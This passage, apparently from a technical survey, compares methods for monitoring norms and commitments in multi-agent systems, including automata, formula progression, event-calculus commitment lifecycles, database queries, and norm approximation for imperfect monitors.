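1. It intercepts messages and turns their contents into propositions.
2. It rewrites the formula with rules by Dov Gabbay so that no future operator remains inside a past operator. For example, Y F *d* says that in the previous state a delivery was still to come or was just taking place. After the first state, this is equivalent to Y *d* ∨ F *d*.
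3. It builds a separate deterministic automaton for each past subformula. While the agents interact, this automaton outputs whether the subformula is true now.
4. It replaces each past subformula with a new proposition that stands for this output. The rest of the formula refers only to the present and future, and the monitor translates it into an alternating automaton with counters.

The weekly-report commitment illustrates the third and fourth steps. Its condition ¬*c* S (*p* ∧ ¬*c*) means that the customer has paid and has not cancelled since. A two-state automaton, with states "subscribed" and "not subscribed", can compute it. A payment without a cancellation moves the automaton to "subscribed", a cancellation moves it to "not subscribed", and otherwise the state does not change. If *u* stands for "subscribed", the whole requirement becomes G(*u* → *r*), and the main automaton does not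 have to keep track of the payment.

This is an efficient way to handle the past, because it reduces each past subformula to its current truth value. Cranefield and Winikoff's 2008 progression rules instead carry past operators forward from state to state. A more important difference is that Spoletini and Verdicchio's language for commitments has no operators for fulfilment and violation, which are conditions of the automaton in their monitor. A designer therefore cannot write a rule such as the library fine, which applies when someone has violated another rule.

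### Monitoring after the first breach

The DFA cannot leave the state "broken". This is fine for a single expectation, which an agent can violate only once, but not for a norm that applies repeatedly. Suppose a designer writes the merchant's whole rule as one formula, G(*o* → X(¬*o* U *p*)), and translates it into a DFA. After the first premature order, the formula is false for every continuation. The monitor then returns "permanently violated" at every step, whether the customer follows the rule from then on or places another ten orders without paying.

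One remedy is to start a new copy of the small DFA for ¬*o* U *p* after each order. If the customer orders in s1 and s2 and pays in s3, the first copy ends in "broken" and the second in "paid". Cranefield and Winikoff's checker produces the same results, since it also tracks each triggering of a rule separately. The overhead is modest because copies in the same DFA state make the same moves from then on, so the monitor can move them together and needs only a list of the orders in each state.

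Maggi and colleagues keep one automaton per rule and change what happens after a breach. They want monitoring to continue because people sometimes have good reasons to break a rule, for example when a hospital specialist deviates from procedure to save a life. Their software offers three strategies:

- *Ignore* leaves the rule permanently violated and continues to monitor the other rules.
- *Reset* returns the rule's automaton to its initial state.
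- *Skip* returns it to its state just before the breach, as if the offending event had not occurred.

The investor's first rule has the same form as the merchant's, with money received in place of an order and an investment in place of a payment. The table shows how the rule applies to one of Maggi and colleagues' traces. "Open" means the investor still has to invest, and the last column shows the result of starting one monitor for each receipt of money.

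| Event | Ignore | Reset | Skip | One monitor per receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | open | open | open | first open |
| money | violated | violated, then satisfied | violated, then open | first violated, second open |
| low risk | violated | satisfied | open | second open |
| money | violated | open | violated, then open | second violated, third open |
| bonds | violated | satisfied | satisfied | third fulfilled |
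| **Breaches counted** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **2** |

Reset misses a breach here because it also erases the record of the money that the investor has not yet invested. The difference is larger in another of their traces, where an investor buys bonds once and later receives a high yield three times. Skip counts three violations of the ban on combining the two, while reset counts only one because the automaton no longer records the bonds after the first violation.

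Maggi and colleagues conclude that the best strategy depends on the application. Skip gives the more accurate count in both examples, but it suits forbidden events better than missed deadlines. Suppose a merchant must deliver within two states of an order and never does. When the deadline passes, skip returns the automaton to the point where one state remained, so every further state without a delivery counts as another violation. One monitor per order would report a single late delivery. An institution that charges a daily fine might want the repeated reports, but one that counts offences would not.

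A program can build any of these strategies into the automaton in advance by redirecting each transition that leads to a violation. Processing each event still takes constant time, but changing the strategy means building a new automaton. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) described existing recovery mechanisms as ad hoc and left their formal basis to future work. The later metaconstraints let designers state formally what should follow a violation.

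### Progressing the formula twice

A monitor can also rewrite the formula as the trace grows. *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011) presents this rewriting, called progression, as an alternative to automata for LTL3, the logic with the values true, false and undecided. The monitor reports a verdict when the formula becomes "true" or "false". However, simplifying a formula does not always show that it cannot be satisfied. For example, progression leaves the seller's conflicting duties about disclosure, F *b* ∧ G ¬*b*, unchanged for as long as the seller discloses nothing.

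Winkler and colleagues solve this by adding a satisfiability test, which determines whether any finite trace makes a given formula true. Their algorithm performs three steps for each new state:

1. It progresses the formula as if the trace ended in this state. This always gives "true" or "false", which shows whether the trace so far satisfies the rule.
2. It progresses the formula again as if more states will follow. The result is what the agents still have to satisfy, and the monitor keeps it for the next round.
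3. If step 1 gave "true", it tests whether a continuation can satisfy the negation of the remaining formula. If so, the verdict is "currently satisfied", and otherwise "permanently satisfied". If step 1 gave "false", it tests the remaining formula itself. The verdict is "currently violated" if a continuation can satisfy it, and "permanently violated" if none can.

Only step 1 needs special rules for the end of a trace, and these follow LTLf. In the last state, X φ becomes false, X_w φ (weak next) becomes true, and F φ and G φ each hold exactly when φ does.

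Their example is X_w G *a* ∧ F *b*. It could describe a courier who must keep a tracking device on (*a*) from the second state onwards and deliver a parcel (*b*) at some point. The trace is {*a*}, {*a*}, {*a*, *b*}, so the device is always on and the courier delivers the parcel in the third state.

| New state | If the trace ends here | What remains if it continues | Satisfiability test | Verdict |
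|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | true ∧ false = false | G *a* ∧ F *b* | G *a* ∧ F *b* is satisfiable | currently violated |
| {*a*} | true ∧ false = false | G *a* ∧ F *b* | G *a* ∧ F *b* is satisfiable | currently violated |
| {*a*, *b*} | true ∧ true = true | G *a* | F ¬*a* is satisfiable | currently satisfied |

In the third state, the courier has done everything required so far but could still switch the device off. If that happened in a fourth state, both progressions would give "false", and the verdict would be "permanently violated".

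The DFA for this formula has four states, which correspond to the original formula, G *a* ∧ F *b*, G *a* and "false". The progression monitor produced the first three formulas and never constructed the fourth. In general, progression with suitable simplification produces only finitely many different formulas, each corresponding to a DFA state. The formulas therefore eventually repeat, so the monitor can store and reuse the results of earlier satisfiability tests.

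In theory, the formula's length can still grow exponentially with the trace, because one progression step can double it. Satisfiability testing for LTLf is also PSPACE-complete. Some rules need fewer satisfiability tests. A trace that satisfies a co-safety property such as ¬*o* U *p* satisfies it permanently, so the monitor can skip the test after a payment. A violation of a safety property such as G ¬*a* is also permanent, so the monitor can skip the test then too.

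### The 2026 comparison

Winkler and colleagues compared three monitors. The first builds a DFA before it starts monitoring, and the second uses only progression. The third starts with progression while a separate thread builds the DFA, then switches to the DFA if it is ready in time. They tested the monitors on two sets of formula-trace pairs and stopped any run that reached 180 seconds.

The first set has 4,471 pairs. Its formulas come from the 2025 edition of a competition for programs that synthesise systems from temporal specifications, and its traces are 500 states long. The second set, with 3,637 pairs, is closer to the monitoring of norms. A program extracted rules from real event logs of business processes, and each monitor then checked the conjunction of a log's rules against traces from the same log. The results for this second set were:

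| Monitor | Pairs solved | Share | Median time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA, built with the tool Spot | 2,621 | 72% | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 97% | 0.19 s |
| Combined | 3,577 | 98% | 0.11 s |

Another DFA tool, Lydia, also solved 2,621 pairs. Across both sets, progression solved 18% more pairs than the DFA method, and the combined monitor solved about 30% more. Where both basic methods succeeded, the DFA monitor was about twice as fast on average. The medians in the table exaggerate this advantage because progression's median includes harder problems on which the DFA method failed.

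Almost all the DFA timeouts occurred during construction, which generally took more than 90% of the DFA monitor's total time. This is a disadvantage when each formula is used to check only one trace. As Winkler and colleagues acknowledge, a marketplace that applies the same rules to thousands of transactions could build the DFA overnight and reuse it. Progression could also reuse work if it kept its stored results from one trace to the next, which would amount to building the DFA gradually.

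Progression can struggle to reach permanent verdicts, which matters for norms. Whenever the DFA monitor succeeded and progression timed out, the final verdict was permanent. To reach such a verdict, the solver must prove that no suitable continuation exists, which is harder than finding one. The business traces may have exposed this weakness only rarely, because a program had extracted the rules from the same logs, so most traces probably complied with most rules. Traces with many violations would be a harder test for progression.

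For a single norm, such as the merchant's, the DFA has only a few states and a designer could draw it by hand. Progression becomes more attractive when the monitor has to check many rules together to detect conflicts, because their conjunction is a large formula. Winkler and colleagues add that progression can report the status of each rule within the conjunction, which they consider hard with a single DFA. Maggi and colleagues' labels also provide this information, but they make the automaton larger because it cannot merge some states that a plain DFA could.

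### Rules with numbers

Many trading rules involve prices, quantities or dates. Winkler and colleagues extend LTLf with linear arithmetic, so a formula can compare the values of numerical variables in the current state with their values in the next. For example, if *x* is the current bid and *x′* the next, G(*x′* > *x*) requires every bid to exceed the one before. The comparison counts as true in the last state, where there is no next bid.

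To progress such a comparison, the monitor substitutes the current value for *x*. If the bid is 3, *x′* > *x* becomes *x* > 3 for the next state. In one of their examples, G(*x′* > *x*) ∧ F(*x* = 2), the values must keep rising and one of them must equal 2. After a first value of 0, the remaining formula can still be satisfied and the verdict is "currently violated". If the next value is 3, all later values must exceed 3, so none can be 2 and the verdict is "permanently violated".

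An ordinary DFA gives the wrong verdict in this example because it treats "greater than the previous value" and "equal to 2" as unrelated propositions. After the values 0 and 3, it still has a path to an accepting state, so it reports "currently violated". An earlier method by Felli and colleagues corrects this with constraint graphs, which record how the comparisons along each path restrict the variables. These graphs can be infinite, in which case their construction never finishes.

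No algorithm can always give the correct verdict for every arithmetic rule. A formula can describe a simple computer that has two counters and can add one, subtract one and test for zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, given enough time. Suppose the rule requires the variables to change exactly as the machine's counters would and the machine to stop eventually. While the machine is running, the correct verdict is "currently violated" if it will eventually stop and "permanently violated" if it never will. A monitor that always gave the correct verdict would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

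Several useful classes of rules avoid this difficulty. Progression monitoring always terminates if all the arithmetic conditions in a rule belong to one of two types:

- *Monotonicity constraints* compare rational variables with each other or with constants, without addition. They can require that a price never rises and stays at or below 30, or that each bid exceeds the previous one.
- *Integer periodicity constraints* test whether integer variables are equal, compare them with constants, or restrict their remainders after division. They can require an action to fall on every seventh day.

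Winkler and colleagues also prove termination for some safety and co-safety rules that contain addition. In a co-safety rule of the form φ U ψ, only φ has to satisfy the restrictions, because φ may have to hold in any number of states. Their example is (*x* < *y*) U X(*x* + *y* = 27). For safety rules, the restrictions apply to the condition that ends the duty, and a duty that never ends has no such condition. The theorem therefore covers an auction rule that each bid must exceed the previous one by at least 5, although "at least 5 more" is not a monotonicity constraint.

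The DFA method is guaranteed to terminate for both types of constraint and for rules with "bounded lookback", which limits how far back dependencies between values can reach. Whether progression always terminates for those rules is an open question.

In the experiments with arithmetic, progression solved 32 of 36 problems and the DFA method solved 19. Progression solved all 19 of those too, and took on average 28% as long. The advantage is clear, but the sample is small. Winkler and colleagues collected the problems from examples for existing tools because they knew of no comprehensive set.

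Even with arithmetic, each formula has a fixed number of variables, so it cannot by itself tell apart the orders of a merchant who may have any number of them open. Starting one monitor per order would help here too. When order 417 arrives, the system can start a monitor for F(*m* = 417), where *m* is the number of the order that a customer has just paid for. Progression is certain to terminate because this formula only compares an integer with a constant.

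## Following a commitment through its lifecycle

A monitor for F(*m* = 417) can show that the customer has paid for order 417. If there is no payment, it cannot show that the customer still owes the money, because the merchant may have waived the debt or transferred it to another firm. A commitment has a status as well as content, and the agents' messages can change that status.

### States and operations

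In the usual notation, C(x, y, *p*) means that the debtor x is committed to the creditor y to bring about *p*. A conditional commitment CC(x, y, *q*, *p*) turns into C(x, y, *p*) once *q* holds. Researchers have proposed several lifecycles for commitments. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, combine them into one with eight operations:

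| Operation | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| create | an event chosen by the designer, such as a promise | the commitment becomes active |
| detach | *q* comes true | the conditional commitment ends and C(x, y, *p*) becomes active |
| expire | the time limit for *q* passes | the conditional commitment ends without a breach |
| discharge | *p* comes true as required | satisfied |
| violate | *p* does not come true, or does not stay true, as required | violated |
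| cancel | an act, usually by the debtor | cancelled |
| release | an act, usually by the creditor | the commitment ends |
| replace | an act that changes the debtor or the creditor | the commitment ends and a new one becomes active |

In some older lifecycles, a debtor who cancels a commitment thereby violates it. Chesani and colleagues separate the two because an agent cancels by acting but violates by failing to act. A debtor can cancel only before the deadline, but a merchant who cannot deliver by Friday could still avoid a violation by cancelling on Thursday. The designer can prevent this by restricting who may cancel, or by making the cancellation create a new duty. In one of their examples, a driver receives a fine on day 31 and has until day 61 to pay. On day 40 the driver contests the fine, which cancels the commitment to pay and creates a commitment to provide evidence by day 45.

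Traditionally, only the debtor can create a commitment, so no agent can impose a debt on another. Chesani and colleagues let the designer decide who can create one, since some societies have hierarchies. For example, a father who tells his son to do his homework creates a commitment for the son, who may still disobey. The researchers acknowledge that this flexibility brings risks. In an open marketplace, the traditional restriction seems the safer default.

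In *A Logical Model of Social Commitment for Agent Communication*, Verdicchio and Colombetti add a stage before the commitment exists. A request creates a "precommitment", which becomes a commitment only if the receiver accepts. An order creates the commitment directly, so the sender needs the authority to give it. They also treat an ordinary statement as the sender's commitment to its truth.

### The event calculus

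To track these changes, Chesani and colleagues use the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It derives what is true at each time from a log of events. Facts that can change over time are called *fluents*. The designer specifies which events initiate (start) a fluent and which terminate (end) it, and a general rule does the rest:

A fluent holds at time t if an event initiated it at some earlier time t₀ and no event has terminated it between t₀ and t.

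A fluent therefore persists until the log contains an event that ends it, and the designer has to describe only the changes. Chesani and colleagues illustrate this with a light switch. Pressing the switch initiates the fluent "light on" if the light is off, and terminates it if the light is on. If the light is on at the start and someone presses the switch at times 3 and 7, the light is on up to time 3, off from time 4 to time 7, and on again from time 8. Each press takes effect only after the moment it occurs, which matters for deadlines.

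In an earlier version by Pınar Yolum and Munindar Singh, a commitment was a fluent that either held or did not, so once the commitment had ended, the fluent did not show whether the debtor had kept the promise or cancelled it. Chesani and colleagues use a separate fluent for each status, such as "commitment c is active" or "commitment c is violated". A discharge terminates "commitment c is active" and initiates "commitment c is satisfied". Other rules can refer to these fluents, much as the rule for the library fine refers to Viol.

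The classical event calculus is used to query an existing log. A monitor has to give current results while the log is still growing, so Chesani and colleagues use a *reactive* version, called REC, which updates the fluents as each event arrives.

### Deadlines and compensation

Chesani and colleagues add time intervals to the content of a commitment, in two forms:

- e(t₁, t₂) *p* requires the debtor to bring about *p* at some time from t₁ to t₂. The commitment is satisfied as soon as this happens, and violated once t₂ has passed without it.
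- u(t₁, t₂) *p* requires *p* to hold throughout the interval. The commitment is violated as soon as *p* fails, and satisfied only once the interval is over.

A commitment without a deadline can be satisfied but never violated, just as no finite trace can refute F *p*.

Consider a purchase, adapted from King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*. If the customer pays within ten days of a quote, the merchant will ship within five days of the payment. A second rule, adapted from Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, says that a merchant who misses the shipping deadline must refund 110% of the price within nine days. The log for order 417 might look like this:

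| Day | Event | Change in status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the merchant quotes $40 | the conditional commitment becomes active, and the customer has until day 11 to pay |
| 8 | the customer pays $40 | the condition is met, and the merchant has until day 13 to ship |
| 14 | the clock reports a new day | the shipping commitment is violated, and the merchant has until day 23 to refund $44 |
| 16 | the merchant ships | none, because the deadline has passed |
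| 20 | the merchant refunds $44 | the refund commitment is satisfied |

If the customer had released the merchant on day 10, the shipping commitment would have ended and the clock event on day 14 would have changed nothing.

The clock event is necessary because the rules apply only when an event occurs. Without it, the monitor would not report the violation until the late shipment on day 16. On day 14, the refund rule has to check whether the shipping commitment is still active and past its deadline. If it checked for "violated" instead, it would not fire that day, because the new status takes effect only after the event that causes it.

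The two main papers by Chesani's group record compensation differently. In *Monitoring Time-Aware Commitments Within Agent-Based Simulation Environments*, Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2011) give the original commitment the status "compensated" as soon as the compensating commitment comes into existence, though they mention the alternative of waiting until the debtor has satisfied it. Under the first rule, a merchant who never paid the refund would still have a "compensated" shipping commitment on record. The 2012 paper has no such status. The original commitment stays violated or cancelled, and the compensation is another commitment. This version is more useful to an auditor because a late shipment stays on record as a violation even after a refund.

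### The car rental test

The main example in the 2012 paper is a car rental contract with a log of nine events. John rents a car for days 10 to 20 at $50 a day, and his secretary pays the $500 on day 9. This satisfies John's commitment because the payment rule allows anyone to pay. The car breaks down on day 13. The agency pays the fixed $200 compensation the next day but replaces the car on day 18, three days late. It owes John another $60, at $20 for each day of delay, and pays it on day 30. The monitor reports two violations, one of the guarantee that the car would work and one of the promise to replace it within two days.

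The monitor computes both amounts from the log, which would be impossible with plain propositions. However, the published rules show how easily a designer can make a mistake. The rule for the guarantee lists the customer as debtor and the agency as creditor, but the text of the paper has them the other way round. A monitor that followed this rule would report John as responsible for the breakdown. The rule for the $60 has the timing problem described above. It checks on day 18 whether the promise to replace the car is already violated, but the log contains no event between day 14 and day 18 that could have violated it. The example seems to rely on a clock event that the log does not show.

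Chesani and colleagues released jREC, a Java tool that displays the status of each commitment in a graphical interface. They also wrote a faster version in Prolog, a logic programming language. On a laptop, this version processed a log of 6,000 events involving 200 customers and 200 cars in 277 seconds, and the slowest event took 0.29 seconds. Using up to 50 times as many contract clauses made no significant difference. With 20,000 cars, the total time rose to 3,467 seconds and the slowest event took about 2.5 seconds.

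This is fast enough for a rental agency, but the monitor never discards old events, so each new event takes longer to process than the ones before. Chesani and colleagues suggest a "statute of limitations" that would remove events after some time, but they had not yet tried it. They found no benchmark for commitment monitors and did not run other monitors on their logs.

They cite a model checker that took one second to verify a payment protocol with 10 agents and about 18 minutes with 20. This shows that verifying a design scales badly, but not that Cranefield and Winikoff's checker does, since theirs examines only one recorded path.

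Variables in the rules can also cause a problem that propositional monitors do not have. Suppose a husband has promised to have some food ready for dinner, without saying which. He buys a pizza at time 20, and the monitor reports that he has kept a promise to buy pizza. When he buys a chicken at time 30, the monitor adds a second answer, that he has kept a promise to buy chicken. If his wife has already complained about the pizza, the second answer comes too late. A monitor based on TruncS never revises a verdict, but with REC the designer has to follow certain restrictions to get the same guarantee.

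### Keeping the original wording or rewriting it

Instead of progressing a commitment's content, Verdicchio and Colombetti keep the original and evaluate it from the event that created the commitment. In the notation used here, their definition says that a commitment with content φ, created by event *e*, is fulfilled if it still exists and

A(true S (*e* ∧ φ))

where A means "on every path that passes through the current state". On each such path, *e* must have happened now or earlier, and φ must have been true at that moment. For a violation, ¬φ replaces φ. If neither condition holds, the commitment is pending.

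Their example is a commitment, made at 4 pm, to the truth of "it will rain until midnight". If it is still raining at 6 pm, the commitment is pending, because the rain may or may not last. If the rain stops at 6:01 pm, the sentence was false at 4 pm on every remaining path, so the commitment is violated. Progression gives the same result, because the formula *rain* U *midnight* stays unchanged while it rains and becomes "false" at 6:01 pm.

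The methods agree here but differ when a commitment cannot be kept. Under Verdicchio and Colombetti's definition, a self-contradictory commitment is violated as soon as an agent makes it, because A covers all possible futures. With TruncS, a monitor may report the violation late or never. The rewriting does not cause this, since Winkler and colleagues' progression monitor also uses rewriting and detects such contradictions immediately.

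In Verdicchio and Colombetti's logic, a fulfilled or violated commitment keeps that status until somebody cancels it, while Cranefield and Winikoff's expectations disappear after the state that settles them. A lasting status is useful to an institution that wants to list all past breaches. However, a debtor with the power to cancel could clear its own record by cancelling the commitments it has violated. Verdicchio and Colombetti note that a further rule could forbid cancelling a commitment that has already been fulfilled or violated.

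### Commitments as database queries

Businesses already store most of the relevant events in databases. Cupid, the language that Chopra and Singh designed, therefore treats the status of a commitment as the result of a query. The merchant's promise to ship looks like this:

```
commitment Delivery merchant to customer
create quote
detach pay[, quote + 11]
discharge ship[, pay + 6]
```

The upper limit of an interval is not part of it, so "quote + 11" allows payment up to ten days after the quote. Cupid translates each status into operations on tables:

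- *Created*: there is a quote.
- *Detached*: there is a quote and a payment in time for the same order.
- *Discharged*: there is a shipment in time, together with the quote or the payment.
- *Expired*: there is a quote, but no payment in time.
- *Violated*: there is a quote and a payment in time, but no shipment in time.

A single query for "violated" returns every order whose shipment is overdue. The parties can run it at any time, so they do not need to rely on clock events or update a stored status when an event arrives.

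The tables contain order numbers, so a query can match each payment to its order, which Cranefield and Winikoff's propositional checker could not do. If payments did not include the order number, no query could make this match, and the commitment could never become detached or discharged. Chopra and Singh give a test that finds such mistakes from the specification alone.

Another test checks the deadlines. Suppose the merchant must ship within six days of a customs inspection. If the inspection never takes place, the merchant can delay shipping indefinitely without violating the commitment. To prevent this, the designer must count each shipping deadline from an event that is certain to have occurred, such as the payment.

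Cupid also handles early performance better than REC. Suppose the merchant ships on day 3 and the customer pays on day 8. In Cupid, the shipment satisfies the commitment as soon as the payment is in the database. Under the rules of Chesani and colleagues, the commitment to ship begins only with the payment, and only a later shipment can satisfy it. They describe how to change this but had not implemented the change.

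The 2015 paper leaves out cancellation and release to save space, though Chopra and Singh consider both straightforward to add. They had not yet measured how fast the queries run.

### When the two parties' records differ

In practice, the debtor and the creditor may each have their own database. Suppose the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until delivery. The customer's database shows that the merchant must now ship, but the merchant has no record of the payment. The merchant could violate the commitment without knowing it was due.

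Tosca, the method of King and colleagues, prevents such disagreements from becoming permanent. It takes a communication protocol and a set of Cupid commitments, identifies the information each party might lack, and adds messages for forwarding it. In the example, the customer can forward the record of the payment to the merchant.

The two databases need to agree only in part. Whenever the creditor concludes that a commitment is created, detached or violated, the debtor must be able to conclude the same, because these statuses increase what the creditor expects. Whenever the debtor concludes that a commitment is discharged or expired, the creditor must be able to do so too, because these statuses reduce what the creditor expects. King and colleagues prove that the parties can always restore this agreement by sending more messages, assuming that delays and clock errors are too small to affect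 any deadline. However, Tosca cannot force anyone to forward a message, and a party that benefits from the disagreement may prefer not to.

### A lifecycle as a set of norms

An organisation such as a marketplace can also monitor the lifecycle itself. Mehdi Dastani, Leendert van der Torre and Neil Yorke-Smith treat the lifecycle as a generic interaction protocol and express it as norms, which the organisation monitors and enforces. This lets each organisation choose its own lifecycle by choosing its norms, which is useful because researchers disagree about the right one.

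Suppose a marketplace wants to stop merchants from cancelling once the customer has paid. In the event calculus, the designer can restrict the rule for cancelling so that a late cancellation has no effect. The merchant's message then changes nothing, and the commitment stays active. With a norm, the designer can instead write

(¬*g* S *p*) ▷ ¬*k*

where *p* is the payment, *g* the delivery and *k* the merchant's cancellation. The cancellation may still take effect, but the monitor reports it as a breach, and a further rule can impose a penalty. The norm suits cases where holding the merchant to the contract would be pointless, for example because the goods no longer exist.

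### Comparison with temporal-logic monitors

A lifecycle monitor handles calendar time, data and changes of status more easily than a monitor for temporal formulas. Temporal formulas can include cancellation (as *r* W *c* does for the weekly reports), release and a change of creditor, but the designer must add each of these to every formula that needs it. In the event calculus, one set of rules covers them for all commitments. Temporal-logic monitors with arithmetic can also handle data, but they still need one copy per order.

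Temporal formulas describe complicated behaviour better than REC does. In REC, a commitment's content is a property that must come true, or stay true, within an interval. The merchant's constraint ¬*o* U *p* has neither form. A designer can still express it by adding a fluent "unpaid", which an order initiates and a payment terminates, and by treating an order as a breach whenever "unpaid" holds. This amounts to building the formula's three-state automaton by hand, and a longer formula would take more work and make mistakes more likely. Chesani and colleagues acknowledge that REC cannot easily express periodic commitments, so the promise of weekly reports would be awkward to write.

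The lifecycle rules also apply to each commitment separately, so by themselves they do not detect conflicts such as the one between the seller's duties to disclose the buyer's name and to keep it secret. REC would show both commitments as active until the seller disclosed the name or a deadline passed, long after an anticipatory monitor could have reported the conflict. Chesani and colleagues mention work that uses REC to detect such conflicts.

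Designers could combine approaches, using event-calculus rules to create, release and cancel commitments, and to start or stop a progression monitor for the content of each one. Verdicchio and Colombetti's logic already separates these two tasks, because an agent can commit to any temporal formula, but their paper doesn't describe a working monitor.

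## When the monitor cannot observe everything or look far ahead

The methods described so far assume that the trace is complete and correct, but a monitor records only what its sensors, message logs and access rights allow, even in a virtual world such as Second Life. If a lifecycle monitor misses a customer's payment, it will wrongly list the customer as a debtor, and a path checker working from the same log will make the same mistake.

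### Imperfect monitors

Suppose a monitor uses the merchant's order book and bank statement to check the merchant's rule, which forbids a second order before the first is paid for. The statement shows each transfer from the customer but not its purpose, so the monitor cannot tell a payment for an order from the purchase of a gift card.

| | First event | Second event | Third event | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
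| Trace A | order | payment | order | yes |
| Trace B | order | gift card purchase | order | no |
| Monitor's record of either | order | transfer | order | unknown |

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) defines a monitor by a finite set of yes-or-no queries it can run on a state. Two states are indistinguishable if all the queries return the same answers for both. Two traces are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every position. The monitor reports a violation if every trace indistinguishable from the actual one violates the norm, and compliance if every such trace complies. Otherwise its verdict is "undefined". A monitor is imperfect for a norm if at least one possible trace leads to this verdict.

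Whether a monitor is imperfect depends on the norm and on what the agents can do. The bank-statement monitor is perfect for a rule that the customer must transfer some money between orders. It is also perfect for the merchant's rule if the merchant sells no gift cards.

"Undefined" differs from LTL3's "undecided", which later states may still resolve. In the table, the missing information is about the past, and no later order or transfer will show what the second event was.

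*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) had earlier described each monitor by the whole traces it can tell apart, without deriving this from individual states. The paper studies how to combine imperfect monitors into an ideal one, which detects every violation of the norms in question. For example, a second monitor might record only gift card sales. It could not check the merchant's rule alone without a record of orders, but together the two monitors can distinguish trace A from trace B. The 2013 paper allows any LTL formula as a norm and evaluates it on infinite traces. This covers more norms than the 2014 approach but is less directly usable by a running monitor, which has seen only a finite trace.

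### Replacing the norm with one that the monitor can check

When adding sensors is too expensive or impossible, Alechina and colleagues keep the monitor and change the norm. Their norms have the usual three parts: a condition, a content that the agent must or must not bring about, and a deadline.

In one example, cars must not exceed 60 mph on a stretch of road, and the only possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80. A camera can tell only whether a car is travelling faster than 70. It therefore detects a violation at 80, but the verdict is undefined at 60 and 70.

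The method rewrites each part of the norm using only the monitor's queries. An *inner approximation* is true only in states where the original is true, and covers as many of them as the queries allow. An *outer approximation* is true in all states where the original is true, and in as few others as possible. The choice between them always favours the agent:

| Part of the norm | In an obligation | In a prohibition |
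|---|---|---|
| Condition | inner: the norm applies less often | inner: the norm applies less often |
| Content | outer: easier to fulfil | inner: harder to breach |
| Deadline | inner: comes later, or never | outer: the ban ends sooner |

The inner approximation of "driving at 70 or 80" is "driving faster than 70", so the new prohibition applies only to cars at 80. If the norm is instead an obligation to drive at 60, the outer approximation is "driving at 60 or 70", with the same effect. (The paper gives "faster than 70" here, which contradicts its own definition and looks like a slip.)

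Every violation of the new norm is also a violation of the original, so the monitor never flags a compliant agent. Alechina and colleagues also prove that the new norm is optimal, meaning that any other norm with this guarantee that uses the same queries misses at least as many violations. Both results hold for every system that fits the designer's background facts, such as a car having only one speed at a time. They chose not to tailor the new norm to one system, because such a norm might rely on an accidental regularity and fail as soon as the agents gained a new action.

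The monitor can therefore miss violations. In this example, the camera never catches a driver at 70. If the camera could not distinguish any speeds, the inner approximation would be "false", so nobody could violate the new prohibition. The monitor may also report a breach of an obligation late, because the new deadline can fall after the original one.

Agents may also adapt to the monitor. Alechina and colleagues say that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But a driver who learns how the camera works has no reason to fear a fine at 70, so publishing the approximation amounts to raising the limit. The designer can choose between a few accurate cameras that enforce the correct limit in a few places and many cheap ones that enforce a higher limit along more of the road.

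Avoiding false accusations makes sense when violations lead to penalties. A hospital that wants to investigate every possible breach would instead need a monitor that misses no violations, and could get one by swapping the inner and outer approximations.

Finding the approximation can take exponential time. The algorithm considers every combination of answers to the queries: 16 for four queries and more than a million for twenty. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this, since the paper shows that the problem is at least as hard as one whose solutions, under a standard assumption in cryptography, can be exponentially long. However, the designer has to find the approximation only once. Checking the new norm then takes time proportional to the length of the trace, and the monitor needs to store only whether the norm is currently in force.

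### Inferring what the sensors missed

A monitor often has no authority to change the norm, for instance when it checks compliance with a law or a signed contract. It may still be able to infer some of the events it did not observe. If a window was closed a moment ago and is open now, and only one action can open it, someone must have performed that action. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), by Natalia Criado and Jose Such, reconstructs unobserved actions in this way. In their experiments, this significantly increased the number of violations and fulfilments the monitor detected.

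That work takes the sensors as given. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, asks which sensors to install on a limited budget. Her example is a smart home where nobody may raise or lower the temperature setting, or open the window while the air conditioner is on. A sensor on the window costs 1, a sensor on the air conditioner costs 5, and the budget is 5, so the owner can install only one of them. The table follows three actions by the residents:

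| Action | With the window sensor | With the air conditioner sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the air conditioner | not observed | observed |
| Raise the temperature (breach) | not observed | observed and reported |
| Open the window (breach) | observed but not reported | not observed |

The window sensor records the second breach, but the monitor cannot report it because it does not know that the air conditioner is on.

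Criado's monitor keeps a list of facts that it knows to be true or false, and updates it from three sources:

- A sensor may report a fact directly.
- An observed action reveals its preconditions and effects. For example, raising the temperature is possible only if the air conditioner is on.
- A known fact stays known if no unobserved action could have changed it.

The monitor reports a violation only if it can establish that the norm is in force. For a forbidden action, it must also have observed the action. A failure to perform a required action is harder to detect, because the action may have happened without a sensor to record it. The monitor therefore reports such a violation only if a sensor covers the action and recorded nothing before the norm expired.

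Criado proves that every reported violation is real, assuming that the monitor knows the complete initial state, only the agents' actions change the world, and the sensors are always accurate. The last assumption is especially important for obligations, because if a payment sensor fails on the day a customer pays, the monitor will report a violation that never happened. An appendix describes how the designer can account for failure rates when choosing sensors, but this does not restore the guarantee.

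Choosing the best set of sensors is NP-hard. Criado scores a set by how many of the norms' actions and conditions it covers. This score has diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. A greedy method is therefore guaranteed to reach about 32% of the best possible score, and it usually comes much closer. The method builds one set by repeatedly adding the sensor that raises the score most and another by adding the one that raises it most per unit of cost, then keeps the better set.

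### How well the sensor selection worked

Criado tested the method in simulations with randomly generated actions, norms and sensors. The large scenarios had 100 agents and 10 to 50 sensors, and the small ones had 5 agents and 5 to 10 sensors. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs. She compared her monitor with three others:

- One buys the cheapest sensors first.
- A "dynamic" monitor predicts the agents' next actions and changes its active sensors at every step.
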